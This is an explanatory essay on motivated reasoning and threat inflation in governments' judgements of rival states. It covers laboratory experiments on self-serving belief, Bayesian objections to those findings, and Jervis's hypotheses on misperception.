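# Motivated reasoning and threat inflation in judging rival states' intentions

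## What motivated reasoning and threat inflation are

Motivated reasoning is reasoning shaped by a goal, usually the wish to reach a particular conclusion. Threat inflation means presenting a threat as greater, or believing it to be greater, than the evidence available at the time supports. Both are relevant whenever a government judges a rival and some of the people making the judgment stand to gain from a particular answer.

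Suppose an official runs the defence ministry department that tracks a rival country's weapons programme. She receives a report about a new factory there that could make either fertiliser or nerve agent. The photographs fit both possibilities, the purchase records have gaps, and one informant, who may be unreliable, says the factory makes weapons. If she concludes that it makes nerve agent, her department will probably get more money next year. If she concludes that it makes fertiliser, the finance ministry will ask why she needs her current staff. She is honest, but her minister has no other source on the factory and must still decide how far to trust her.

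### Capabilities and intentions

A rival's capabilities are what it can do, and its intentions are what it would choose to do. For example, a stock of nerve agent is a capability, while the rival's intentions include whether it would use the agent, against whom, and after what provocation.

Intelligence services have usually treated capabilities as a more reliable basis for judgment than intentions. According to the CIA's *Notes on Intelligence Estimates*, the intelligence officer's end product is an account of what the enemy can do, with the relative likelihood of each course of action where the information allows. Smith's *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence* describes how the agency, which began with no doctrine of its own, borrowed heavily from the armed forces. The preference for capabilities makes sense because factories, test ranges and armoured divisions take years to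 build and leave physical traces, even if, like the plant in the report, they can be hard to interpret.

Intentions leave fewer traces than arsenals do. In a 1968 research note, the political scientist Robert Jervis defined them as the ways a state expects to act across a wide range of future contingencies. He added that these are seldom worked-out plans, and that a government may not know how it would act. Even a spy in the rival's cabinet could therefore fail to learn its intentions, because the cabinet may not have decided what it would do. A coup or a crisis can also change intentions within days, while the arsenal stays the same.

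Keren Yarhi-Milo, in the 2013 article *In the Eye of the Beholder*, sorts adversaries into expansionist, opportunistic and status quo powers. Opportunistic powers are hard for analysts to identify because they want to gain at others' expense but hold back while the likely losses look high. In quiet periods, they therefore behave much like status quo powers.

Governments also lie about their intentions, so scholars put weight on costly signals, which are acts that a hostile rival would be unlikely to perform because it would lose too much by them. Pulling an army out of a foreign intervention may qualify, but a speech about peace does not, since a government planning an attack would readily give the same speech. Yarhi-Milo argues that officials who already distrust a rival tend to explain even costly signals away as a trick or as a product of economic trouble. Intelligence organisations tend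 to infer intentions from the weapons they count, so in the official's case, a mistake about the factory would lead them to misjudge what the rival wants.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows how wide the gap can be. Russia was known to be able to attack, and in the summer of 2021 Vladimir Putin had published a long essay on the unity of Russians and Ukrainians that alarmed people in Washington. But as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recounts, American intelligence concluded that an invasion was coming only after it obtained specific information about Moscow's plans.

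### Accuracy goals and directional goals

The official's budget gives her a reason to prefer one answer. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review of psychological research that much later work builds on, examines how such a preference affects what people believe. Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the correct conclusion, whatever it is, from directional goals, where the person wants a particular conclusion. Both kinds of goal affect which memories, beliefs and rules of inference people use. People who want to be accurate choose the methods they consider most appropriate, and generally work harder and look at the evidence more closely, while people who want a particular answer choose the methods most likely to yield it. Kunda called both motivated reasoning, although in ordinary use the term means only the directional kind.

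In Kunda's account, people with a directional goal still try to be rational, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they can build a justification that would "persuade a dispassionate observer". Bias affects how they build it. The official remembers that the rival once hid a weapons plant behind a civilian name and that the doubtful informant was once right, but she does not think of the suspicious plants that turned out to make paint. Both memories are true, and together they make a respectable case that the plant produces nerve agent. She cannot see that, if the budget stakes had been reversed, she would have remembered other things and made an equally respectable case for fertiliser. Kunda calls this the "illusion of objectivity".

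What people want to believe therefore affects their judgment most when evidence is thin. If an inspector finds sacks of urea at the plant, the official will give up her theory, whatever that means for her budget. Nobody can inspect a rival's intentions this directly, so officials can still find justifications for several different conclusions.

Raising the stakes of a wrong answer helps only if both kinds of mistake have equally bad consequences. The experimenters whose work Kunda reviewed created accuracy goals by making the consequences of any wrong judgement worse, without making any one conclusion more attractive. Government offices rarely manage that. An official who misses a real weapons plant may lose her career, while one who raises a false alarm usually keeps hers. Fear of losing her career gives an official a directional goal, even when it feels like diligence. A sincere accuracy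 goal reduces bias only when people have a better method available and recognise it as better. In some experiments, the people trying hardest to be accurate let irrelevant details sway them more. Where people seemed to hold both goals at once, Kunda thought they paid closer attention but still leaned towards the answer they wanted.

### Four sources of a wrong estimate

Suppose the official reports that the factory makes nerve agent, but it turns out to make fertiliser. Her error could have happened in four ways that look much alike to an outsider.

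It may have been an honest error under uncertainty, without any bias. If the evidence made weapons 70 per cent likely and she wrote 70 per cent, there will be no weapons in about three such cases out of ten. Realists, who explain foreign policy chiefly by the insecurity of states that cannot be sure of one another, think that much apparent threat inflation is honest error. Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, summarise the realist position that poor information about other states regularly leads to overestimates, and that the largest ones tend to follow a shock such as a surprise attack.

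An unmotivated bias comes from ordinary shortcuts in thinking and serves no interest. The best-known example is the habit of explaining other people's conduct by their character and one's own by circumstances. An official with this bias sees a rival buying arms and concludes that the rival is aggressive, but regards her own country's purchases as a response to provocation. She would make this mistake even if no money depended on the answer. A more recently identified effect may be another example. Pomeroy's *The Damocles Delusion* found that a sense of their own state's power leads people to perceive greater threats, because it encourages them to rely on gut feeling.

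A motivated bias serves a need or interest of the person who holds it, and that person sincerely believes the resulting judgement. The interest may be financial, or it may be a wish to feel safe, which can lead people to understate a threat as easily as to overstate it. In a 2012 essay, the political scientists Stephen Benedict Dyson and Pressman drew on earlier work by Richard Ned Lebow to argue that people play down dangers they can do nothing about and dwell on those they think they can remove. Their example was the American debate on Iran. Whether an air attack would set back Iran's nuclear programme is logically separate from how serious a threat the programme posed, yet commentators who expected an attack to succeed tended to think the threat serious, and those who expected it to fail tended to think the threat modest.

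Strategic exaggeration is describing a threat as larger than the speaker privately believes it to be. In 1947 President Truman wanted money from a reluctant Congress to support Greece and Turkey against communist movements. *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) recounts how his administration set out to frighten the public into agreeing. Dean Acheson, who became Truman's secretary of state, later acknowledged that the campaign had sometimes needed language "clearer than truth". But Acheson plainly did regard Soviet communism as dangerous, so it is somewhat unclear how far his public statements went beyond his private views.

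These sources of error also reinforce one another, because people can mistake someone else's exaggeration for sound evidence. In 1948 General Lucius Clay, the American military commander in Berlin, sent a cable warning that war could come with "dramatic suddenness". Clay admitted years later that his superiors had solicited the cable, according to *High Anxiety*, a study by the Cato Institute, a think tank that argues for a more restrained American foreign policy. A reader in Washington who didn't know about the request would have taken the cable for the local commander's unprompted judgement, and could have reasoned carefully from it and still ended up too alarmed.

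Scholars disagree about whether misperception or deliberate deception does more damage. Dyson and Pressman warn against presuming bad faith. They argue that genuine misperception is as likely as manipulation, because foreign governments try to deceive each other and people have little capacity to sort through the results. A Cato Institute chapter on threat inflation argues instead that the main cause is leaders who purposely mislead the public. It suggests that academics prefer to talk about misperception because it gives them a role in correcting leaders' mistakes. Public statements cannot settle the matter, because sincere and insincere alarmists say the same things, but private papers sometimes can.

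### The benchmark for threat inflation

A definition of threat inflation based on the speaker's sincerity has the same difficulty. Rosenberg reserves "threat inflation" for knowing exaggeration and uses "threat emphasis" for the conduct of people who believe the danger is immense. This distinction matters for judging a politician's honesty, but it is less useful for judging an estimate, which can go beyond the evidence whether or not its author believes it. The broader definition, which covers believing in an exaggerated threat as well as presenting one, is better for judging estimates.

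Calling a threat inflated requires a standard of comparison. Thrall and Cramer describe threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern beyond what "a disinterested analysis would justify", and they concede that many scholars find the definition imperfect. One problem is that disinterested analysts are hard to find, because information about foreign arsenals is expensive to gather and most of the people who have it work for governments or depend on them. Without such analysts, competing interests can sometimes provide a check. For example, an air force that fears for its own budget may correct an army's inflated account of enemy troops.

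Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, offers signs to look for that do not require reading minds. Any one of them is enough in his definition:

- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would credit as plausible
- worst-case assertions on one question after another, when the questions have little to do with each other
- a stricter standard of proof for reassuring intelligence than for alarming intelligence
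- circular argument, in which the rival's hostility proves that it has the weapons and the weapons prove that it is hostile

Suppose an office makes mistakes on five unrelated questions about a rival, and each mistake is as likely to overstate the threat as to understate it. The chance that all five overstate it is one in 32, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation for such a run. The run does not establish a motive, however, because a sincere prior belief that the rival is malevolent would also push all five answers in the same direction.

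Hindsight also makes threat inflation hard to judge. Once inspectors have found the fertiliser, the original report looks foolish, and critics forget how the photographs looked beforehand. Realists emphasise that an estimate that later proved wrong may have been sincere and reasonable when analysts made it, and Thrall and Cramer give this argument fair consideration. The benchmark therefore has to be the evidence available at the time. Later evidence from archives or inspectors can show whether an estimate was true, but not whether it was inflated.

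Whether a threat estimate is reasonable depends on the evidence behind it, not on how events turn out. If the evidence gives a 70 per cent chance that a plant makes nerve agent, an official who reports 70 per cent has done her job, even if the plant makes fertiliser. If the evidence gives only a 20 per cent chance and she tells the minister that weapons are a near certainty, she has inflated the threat, even if inspectors then find nerve agent. The minister got a true answer by luck and would be unwise to rely on her method again. The same standard applies to an official who dismisses a danger that the evidence supports, even if no harm follows.

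Realists also argue that prudent governments must plan for the worst. They often should, but planning for a danger is different from believing it likely. If protective equipment costs 1 unit and would save 50 units of loss in an attack, buying it is worthwhile whenever the chance of attack is above one in 50. A minister who puts the chance at 5 per cent can therefore justify the purchase without claiming that it is 90 per cent. Kaufmann distinguishes threat inflation from this sort of "ordinary conservatism", but the distinction is easy to blur in practice. As the Cato Institute chapter observes, a speaker can inflate a threat without lying, by describing a frightening possibility and leaving out its probability.

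Checking an old estimate against this benchmark means asking what the people who made it believed, who gained from the belief, and what the evidence supported at the time. Diaries, minutes and early drafts are the best guide to belief. Gains show up in budgets, elections and careers, and some go to people who favour a low estimate, such as exporters who want to keep a market or a leader who has promised peace. Warning of a threat can even hurt the person who does it. Rosenberg notes that it hurt Mitt Romney in 2012, when Barack Obama mocked him in a presidential debate for calling Russia the biggest geopolitical threat to the United States.

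A stake in the answer is a reason to check an estimate, but it does not show that the estimate is wrong. The official whose budget depends on the answer may also be the only person in the ministry who has studied the factory properly. Whether she was justified in writing "nerve agent" depends on the photographs, the purchase records and what was known of the informant's history when she wrote it.

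## Laboratory experiments on self-serving belief

In a laboratory, experimenters decide who gains from which answer, and they often know the right answer themselves. This lets them come close to a test that nobody can run on a real threat estimate, which is to reverse the budget stakes and see whether the same official reaches a different conclusion. Four experiments published between 1987 and 2015 give a fair idea of how far people's judgment moves towards the answer that suits them. Two concern the participants' own health, one a lawsuit, and one a partner who may be cheating.

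### Unwelcome news about health

In Kunda's 1987 study of coffee drinkers, men and women read an article reporting that caffeine exposed women to a serious disease, and then said how convinced they were. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Heavy and light drinkers showed no such difference among the men, who had nothing to fear from the finding. The difference among the women also disappeared when Kunda described the health risk as mild. Heavy drinkers therefore seem to have doubted the article because it threatened them, rather than because they disliked any criticism of coffee.

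Kunda did not choose who drank coffee, so the cause is still uncertain. A woman who has drunk five cups a day for ten years and feels well has some evidence about caffeine that a light drinker lacks, so she might reasonably give the article less weight.

In a 1992 experiment, Peter Ditto and David Lopez chose who would get bad news. They told people that they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. According to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, each person put saliva on a test strip and waited. Some believed that a colour change would mean they were healthy, and others that it would mean they had the deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People for whom an unchanged strip was bad news took longer to accept that the test was finished, were more likely to test themselves again,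 and rated the test as less accurate.

Participants in these experiments all looked at the evidence, and those with bad news looked harder than the others. The bias lay in when they stopped checking. Someone who accepts good news at once and checks bad news three times will catch more of the errors in the bad news than in the good. An official who sends every reassuring report back for a second opinion, but accepts every alarming one as it stands, introduces the same kind of bias, even if each second opinion is honest.

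However, the unwelcome result was also the surprising one, because most people who feel well expect a medical test to show that they are healthy. Even a person with no preference would have some reason to recheck a surprising result.

### Taking a side in a lawsuit

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues avoided this complication by using a dispute in which the participants had no earlier experience to draw on. In the case, a motorcyclist is suing a driver for $100,000 after a collision, and the file contains 27 pages of testimony and witness reports. In *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), 98 MBA students at two American universities negotiated in pairs. The experimenters randomly assigned one student in each pair to represent the motorcyclist and the other to represent the driver, and told both that they had received the same file.

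Before bargaining, each student guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the file, and a close guess earned money or points towards a course grade. Each pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment. Every five minutes of delay cost each student $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. If the pair failed to agree, the payment was the judge's award of $30,560, which the students did not know.

In the 26 pairs that began bargaining straight after reading the case file, the motorcyclist's side predicted an award $21,783 higher, on average, than the driver's side did, although both had read the same pages and stood to gain from guessing right. The difference also made agreement harder, and 35 per cent of these pairs failed to settle. Across the whole experiment, which included 23 pairs who received an extra instruction, predictions differed by an average of $6,562 in pairs that settled, compared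 with $41,800 in pairs that did not.

In an earlier experiment with the same lawsuit, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Colin Camerer told some participants which side they were on before they read the file and told others only afterwards. Pairs who knew their roles while reading settled less often than pairs who learned them later. This is probably because people who know their side interpret the testimony in its favour as they read, whereas people who learn it later have already formed a view. Babcock and Loewenstein reviewed this research in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) and concluded that the self-serving bias comes from evaluating information selectively.

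More information does not necessarily reduce self-serving bias. In Thompson and Loewenstein's (1992) *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, people negotiated under the threat of a costly strike. Each side's idea of a fair outcome favored itself, and larger biases predicted longer strikes. Background information about the dispute gave each side more facts to use and made the bias worse.

An intelligence analyst is supposed to be an investigator, not an advocate, so an experiment by Simon, Stenstrom and Read may be more relevant. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) reports that participants in the experiment investigated a case of alleged cheating at a university, some on behalf of the university and some on behalf of the student. The experimenters told all of them to be fair and objective, but the participants' judgments still leaned towards the side they were working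 for.

### Judging a partner one can take from

Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2015), in *Conveniently upset*, built an experiment around guessing what another person is secretly choosing to do, which lawsuits and saliva tests do not require. The first version, with 64 students at a private university in Argentina, appeared in a working paper by Di Tella and Perez-Truglia (2011), also titled *Conveniently Upset*.

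The students played in anonymous pairs, and each began by earning ten tokens for solving short puzzles. One player, the allocator, could then move tokens between their two piles. At the same time, the other player, the seller, chose how to sell all 20 tokens to the experimenter. The seller could get $2 per token, or $1 per token plus an extra $10 that the allocator did not share. The extra payment worked like a bribe, because it enriched the seller and halved the value of the allocator's tokens. The allocator could not see which option the seller chose. An allocator who believed that the seller had taken the bribe could therefore take the seller's tokens and still think of herself as fair.

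The experimenters let some allocators take up to eight of the seller's tokens and others only two, again at random. The sellers did not know about these limits, and the allocators knew this, so an allocator could not infer from her limit how her seller was likely to behave. Allocators who could take eight tokens were nonetheless 40 percentage points more likely to say that their seller had taken the bribe. Their estimates of the share of all sellers who had taken it were also about 20 points higher, even though a correct answer earned $5, more than half of a typical participant's final payment. On average they took six tokens, while the allocators with the lower limit took one and a half.

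With only about 30 allocators, the difference in the estimated share of sellers was not quite significant by the usual standard (p = 0.078). A second version of the game, with 65 allocators and different payoffs, produced a clearer result.

Of the four experiments, this one is the most like the position of a government judging a rival. The allocator forms a belief about another party's hidden and possibly hostile choice. She can profit at that party's expense, and thinking badly of it would excuse her for doing so. Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber (2019), in *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs*, give the example of a national leader who wants a neighbour's land and finds it easier to seize if he believes the neighbour is planning aggression.

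The game omits much of what shapes real threat assessment, however. The allocator plays for a few dollars in a session of about half an hour. She never meets her one partner and has no history with him. She works alone, whereas a threat estimate passes through an organisation whose members draft it, criticise it and are promoted partly on the basis of it. The organisation might correct an individual's bias or amplify it, and the experiment cannot show which. The seller also cannot retaliate, so misjudging him carries no risk of an arms race.

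#### More cynical than whom?

Ging-Jehli and colleagues noticed that the result had two possible explanations. Allocators who could take more might have become too suspicious of their partners, or those who could take little might have been too trusting. To find out, they repeated the game in Zurich with 212 participants and asked 55 other people, who had nothing to gain from either answer, to estimate how many sellers had taken the bribe. They also compared the Argentine estimates with what the sellers had done.

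| Experiment | Sellers who took the bribe | Estimate by allocators able to take 2 tokens | Estimate by allocators able to take 8 tokens | Estimate by neutral observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, first version | 75% | 49% | 69% | none collected |
| Argentina, second version | 66% | 48% | 64% | none collected |
| Zurich | 42% | 33% | 47% | 46% |

In all three cases, the people with the most to gain from a low opinion of their partners judged them roughly correctly, while those with little to gain judged them too favorably. Having something to gain from thinking badly of someone did change beliefs, but mostly by correcting this overly favorable view. The allocators who could take eight tokens were therefore not inflating the threat.

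A short model by Ging-Jehli and colleagues shows why this might happen. Ann divides a sum of money, which the model sets at 1, between herself and Bob, and keeps a share *x*. She does not know whether Bob is deserving. She gives his income a weight of *d*<sub>H</sub> if he is and a smaller weight of *d*<sub>L</sub> if he is not, and she believes with probability *q* that he is undeserving. If *v* is the value of money to the person who receives it, her satisfaction is

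*v*(*x*) + [*q* *d*<sub>L</sub> + (1 − *q*) *d*<sub>H</sub>] *v*(1 − *x*)

minus a penalty that grows as *q* moves away from the truth, because self-deception takes effort and loses her the prize for accuracy. Apart from the penalty, a small increase in *q* changes her satisfaction at the rate of −(*d*<sub>H</sub> − *d*<sub>L</sub>) *v*(1 − *x*). This is always negative, so Ann prefers to think somewhat better of Bob than the facts warrant, since she then gets more pleasure from whatever she leaves him. When she can take more, she leaves him less, and this pull towards a good opinion weakens.

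The model assumes that Ann feels at least a little goodwill towards Bob. Defence ministry officials may feel none towards a hostile state, and it is hard to tell from these games what they would then believe.

Ging-Jehli and colleagues also ran a game that resembles a security problem even more closely. Ann and Bob start with ten chips each. Ann may take any even number of Bob's chips, after which Bob may take chips from Ann, but he has to spend half a chip for every one he takes. If Ann takes all of Bob's chips, he cannot take any of hers. Of the 80 people who played Ann, 50 took everything. Those 50 guessed that Bob would have taken 8.2 chips on average if Ann had taken none, while those who took fewer guessed 4.2.

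The grabbers may have invented a threat to excuse themselves, or they may have sincerely expected to lose eight chips and acted first for that reason. Comparing all the Anns with neutral observers is more informative. The Anns guessed 6.7 chips on average, the observers guessed 6.3, and the Bobs actually took 5.6. These differences were too small to rule out chance, although a sample this size could also have missed a modest bias.

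### Divergence without a motive

The difficulty with the grabbers is an example of a general objection to research on motivated reasoning. Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s argued that every study in the field could be explained without motives, because people's existing beliefs might have made the self-serving conclusion seem more plausible to them. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, restate the objection in terms of Bayes' theorem, the probability rule for revising a belief when new evidence arrives.

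Under this rule, how much a person should change her belief depends on how confident she was beforehand and how credible she finds the new information. Suppose two people read the same scientific report on the climate. Both want the truth, but only the first trusts climate scientists, so she changes her mind while the second barely changes hers. To an outside observer, the second person could appear to be engaging in motivated reasoning, because she rejects a report that contradicts her views. Druckman and McGrath call this the "observational equivalence problem" and argue that it affects most evidence of motivated reasoning about the climate.

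The argument even covers people whose beliefs move in the opposite direction from a message. A listener who thinks a speaker knows the facts and has interests contrary to hers may sensibly infer the reverse of what he tells her. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) made a similar criticism of the standard experiments on political belief, in which party loyalty usually goes together with different prior beliefs about the issue. Closer scrutiny of unwelcome evidence does not by itself show motivated reasoning either, because people also scrutinise arguments that clash with their prior beliefs (Edwards and Smith 1996), which they may hold without wanting them to be true.

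#### A worked example

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 70 per cent chance (odds of 7 to 3) that a rival state is racing to build a new weapon. She then receives five pairs of reports. In each pair, one report should double the odds and the other should halve them. If she treats the reports even-handedly, each pair cancels out, and her estimate is still 70 per cent after all ten.

Now suppose that her department will grow if the rival is racing. She accepts the alarming reports at full value, but she finds some fault with each reassuring one, so that it divides the odds by only 1.2 instead of 2. Each pair then multiplies the odds by 2/1.2, or about 1.67, and after five pairs they are

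(7/3) × (2/1.2)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 30

or 30 to 1. Her belief has gone from 70 per cent to 80, 87, 92, 95 and finally 97 per cent, on evidence that should not have moved it at all. She has never ignored a report, and each reassuring one did lower her estimate a little. An analyst with the opposite interest, who halved the odds after each reassuring report but multiplied them by only 1.2 after each alarming one, would finish at about 15 per cent.

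Smaller biases also add up. If the first analyst divided the odds by 1.8 instead of 2, five pairs would raise her confidence to only 80 per cent, but 20 pairs would raise it to 95. A lot of mixed evidence can therefore make a slightly biased reader more certain, when it should leave her confidence unchanged.

Druckman and McGrath's objection applies here too. A colleague who sees the analyst reach 97 per cent cannot tell whether she marked down the reassuring reports because they were unwelcome or because she had good reason to think the rival was planting them. If she had good reason, the reports never justified a full halving of the odds, and 97 per cent may be the right answer. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give similar analysts the opposite interest and see which reports they marked down.

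#### Designs that escape the objection

Experiments can isolate the effect of an interest by assigning it at random. If a coin toss decides who represents the motorcyclist, the two groups will on average start with the same beliefs and the same trust in witnesses, so any systematic difference between their predictions must come from the assignment. The bargaining studies, the Di Tella experiment and the saliva test all use this design. The coffee study does not, although its comparison with men partly makes up for this.

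Evidence from working life usually lacks this protection. Practising lawyers predict outcomes that favour their own side, but Spamann (2024), following Eigen and Listokin, notes that lawyers have some choice over which side to work for, so a lawyer may have taken a case because she already thought it strong. Similarly, people who believe a country is dangerous may be more likely to seek jobs in the office that watches it. A gap between that office's views and the finance ministry's would therefore not prove that budgets had shaped anyone's beliefs.

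Random assignment doesn't establish which difference between the groups affected their beliefs. In the Di Tella game, an allocator who could take eight tokens knew something that would have alarmed the seller. People find it hard to set aside their own knowledge when guessing what others think, so she may have half-imagined that the seller sensed the danger and took the bribe in self-defence. Ging-Jehli and colleagues raise this possibility in a footnote. Their neutral observers provide a partial test, because some read the instructions for allocators who could take two tokens and others read those for allocators who could take eight. The two groups' estimates did not differ significantly, which counts against the explanation, but 55 people are too few to rule it out.

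### Replications and open questions

Other researchers have replicated two of these findings. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, reran the 1995 motorcycle experiment in a computer laboratory and got results largely in line with the original. The Zurich version of the corruption game reproduced the difference between allocators with a larger sample, in a country where corruption and trust differ from Argentina's. The comparison with neutral observers then changed the interpretation of this difference, which simply repeating the original game could not have done.

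Researchers still disagree about more basic matters. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) lists three open questions: what conditions set off motivated reasoning, which mental processes produce the biased judgment, and how a scientist can tell that a given bias came from a motive, which is also the question behind the Bayesian objection.

Psychologists disagree about which preferences can bias reasoning, and the answer matters a good deal for judging officials or companies. Kunda thought any preference about the outcome could be enough, including a preference for money. Others suspect that a preference biases reasoning only to the extent that it involves a person's sense of who she is. On their view, a coffee drinker resists bad news about coffee more because drinking it is part of her identity than because she would enjoy the next cup. Hutmacher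 and colleagues think relevance to identity is probably the main factor, but they want more research on whether it explains every case. They point to experiments in which something like motivated reasoning appeared even in abstract learning tasks unrelated to the participants' identity.

The corruption game doesn't settle whether money or identity matters more. Allocators could take the tokens whatever they believed, so they had a reason to think badly of the seller only if they also wanted to see themselves as fair. If identity is the main factor, an analyst who has spent 20 years warning about a rival may be more biased than a contractor who merely sells equipment for use against it.

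### Accountability and payment for accuracy

Governments might hope to reduce bias by requiring people to justify their judgments. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, participants who expected to justify their conclusions to others relied less on first impressions when judging guilt in a simulated murder trial. They were also less inclined to blame a person's character for conduct he had little choice about. In one experiment, they predicted a stranger's answers to a personality test more accurately and with less overconfidence than other participants did.

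Accountability reduced these errors only when the experimenters announced it before people saw the evidence. Announcing it afterward, but before people gave their judgment, had no effect. This matches the lawsuit experiments, in which knowing their side affected people most while they read the file. A review panel that questions analysts about a finished estimate may come too late to change how they read the reports.

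None of those participants had a reason to prefer one answer, so it is less clear that accountability restrains someone who wants a particular result. The audience may also matter a great deal, because an official who has to justify her estimate to a minister with a known opinion has a new reason to agree with him.

There is weaker evidence that paying people for accuracy reduces the bias. Babcock and colleagues rewarded close guesses and still found a gap of more than $20,000, and the Di Tella result persisted despite a prize that was large by the standards of the game. Neither team compared paid and unpaid answers to the same question, so payment may have reduced the bias without removing it. In the first Argentine experiment, the unpaid question produced a larger gap than the paid one, but this may be due to differences between the questions rather than to payment. Participants gave a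 yes-or-no answer about one partner for the unpaid question and estimated a percentage of all sellers for the paid one. In Zurich, the yes-or-no question again produced the larger gap, even though correct answers to both questions earned money.

Warning disputants about the bias did not reduce it either. Babcock and colleagues report that those who learned about it expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

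The experimenters had more success when they asked 23 of the pairs, after reading the motorcycle file, to write down the weaknesses in their own case. The average gap between the two sides' predictions fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and only 4 per cent of these pairs failed to settle. Other researchers have reduced several biases by asking people to consider how the opposite conclusion might be true. The instructions may have directly caused part of the drop, because they also told the students that judges' awards often disappoint both sides, and a student who wanted to please the experimenter could have adjusted their prediction accordingly. The students also had little to lose by writing the list, since nobody else's career depended on what it contained.

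## Jervis's hypotheses on misperception and their later tests

The players in the corruption game knew nothing about their partners, whereas governments often judge rivals they have watched for decades. In the 1960s, American scholars disagreed about what their country's experience with the Soviet Union had shown. Spiral theorists thought Moscow mainly wanted to keep what it had, and that its apparent aggression came from fear of the West. Supporters of deterrence thought Moscow was aggressive and would hold back only if the West stood firm. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) argued that the two groups differed only in their view of Soviet intentions, not in their values or general theories, and that the spiral theorists had offered little evidence for their view.

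Jervis proposed 14 hypotheses about how governments misread one another. He drew them from psychology experiments and diplomatic history, and supported them with examples rather than systematic tests.

### How officials misread intentions

Jervis's first hypothesis is that decision-makers fit new information into the beliefs they already hold. He cites an experiment in which Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards, some in the wrong colour, such as red spades. People took longer to recognise the odd cards and sometimes mistook them for normal ones. Similarly, an official needs more and clearer evidence to notice that a rival is doing something unexpected than something expected. The effect is stronger when she is confident in her beliefs and when the evidence is ambiguous, as evidence about intentions usually is.

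People also tend to overlook that evidence for their own theory may fit another theory equally well. In April 1940 Britain and Norway detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the ships to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and the ships' course seemed to confirm this. But an invasion fleet would have started out on the same course, and the invasion of Norway took both countries by surprise. Similarly, while Hitler claimed only areas where Germans lived, he might have wanted either to unite all Germans or to dominate Europe. His seizure of the Czech lands in March 1939 fitted only the second explanation.

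Jervis also hypothesised that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. He suggested that some officials think it is their job to suspect every foreign state, and others feel that suspicion is safer. Training may also contribute. In one experiment, advanced students of police work saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did, probably because they had learned to expect it. Diplomats learn about aggressors whom earlier governments recognised too late, so they may rarely miss an aggressor but often suspect a harmless state. Jervis thought this had happened in the British Foreign Office, whose permanent officials overestimated German aggressiveness before the First World War.

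Governments also see a rival as more centralised and coordinated than it is. They see its finished policies but not the quarrels, misunderstandings and disobedience that produced them, so they look for a single plan behind everything it does, even though they know that no such plan could explain their own policies. In the late 1880s the United States and Germany were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's were carrying out official policy. This made both governments more suspicious.

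Finally, governments often fail to see that their own acts look threatening. A government that means no harm tends to assume that its rival knows this, so it does not see the rival's arms purchases as a sign of fear. This makes it harder to escape a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own defence make another state less safe. Seeing oneself as the rival does can also be unpleasant. Thomas Sanderson, a former head of the British Foreign Office, suggested that the British Empire must look to foreigners like a giant with "gouty fingers and toes" stretching everywhere, who screamed whenever anyone came near, but few of his countrymen could believe that anyone saw them this way.

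Assuming that a rival thinks and plans as one does oneself, which intelligence analysts call mirror imaging, can also make a government too trusting. The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper believed that Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister from 1937 to 1940, made this mistake by supposing that Hitler must want peace because Chamberlain himself did.

### Expectations and wishes

Most of these errors are unmotivated, and Jervis suspected that expectations explained many apparent cases of wishful thinking. In April 1961, American officials hoped that an invasion by exiles would bring down Fidel Castro, and they misjudged the political climate in Cuba. They may have believed what they wanted to believe, but their theory that communist governments were unpopular could explain the mistake by itself. Jervis thought that when expectations and wishes conflicted, people usually believed what they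 expected. American leaders in the 1960s would have liked to believe that North Vietnam was about to negotiate, yet they took ambiguous evidence to mean that it was not.

Jervis did not regard fitting evidence to a theory as necessarily irrational. Scientists routinely explain away odd results, and they would make no progress if they abandoned a good theory after each one. In Jervis's view, Winston Churchill and Neville Chamberlain both fitted ambiguous reports into what they already believed, although only Churchill was right about Hitler. Jervis's 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, set out his doubts at greater length. After allowing for leaders' expectations, he found little good evidence that their wishes and fears regularly distort what they see.

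Jervis had always made some exception for organisations. In his 1968 article, he warned leaders not to let an agency's main task or identity depend on a particular image of a rival. Allen Dulles, a former head of the CIA, had claimed that the agency could judge impartially because it made no policy and was not tied to any weapon. Jervis replied that the CIA would lose its special place in government if the "back alleys" of world politics stopped mattering to American security, so it was not surprising that the agency interpreted information in ways that made those back alleys seem important.

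Jervis gave motive a larger role in *Deterrence and Perception* (winter 1982–83) and acknowledged the change in a footnote. He still listed three barriers to accurate perception that come from ordinary thinking, including overconfidence. For example, when people give a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the right figure, it does so only about 75 per cent of the time. But he added a fourth, defensive avoidance, in which people refuse to take in information that is too threatening.

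His examples came partly from Lebow, who had studied governments that provoked a stronger response than they expected. These included India when it pressed its border claims against China in 1962, the United States when its forces advanced towards the Chinese border in Korea in 1950, and the Soviet Union when it sent missiles to Cuba. Lebow argued that the leaders in all three cases were so preoccupied with what they might lose by holding back that they could not see how their adversaries would react. In 1985 Jervis, Lebow and the political scientist Janice Gross Stein published *Psychology and Deterrence*, which treats leaders' political needs as a major cause of such misjudgements.

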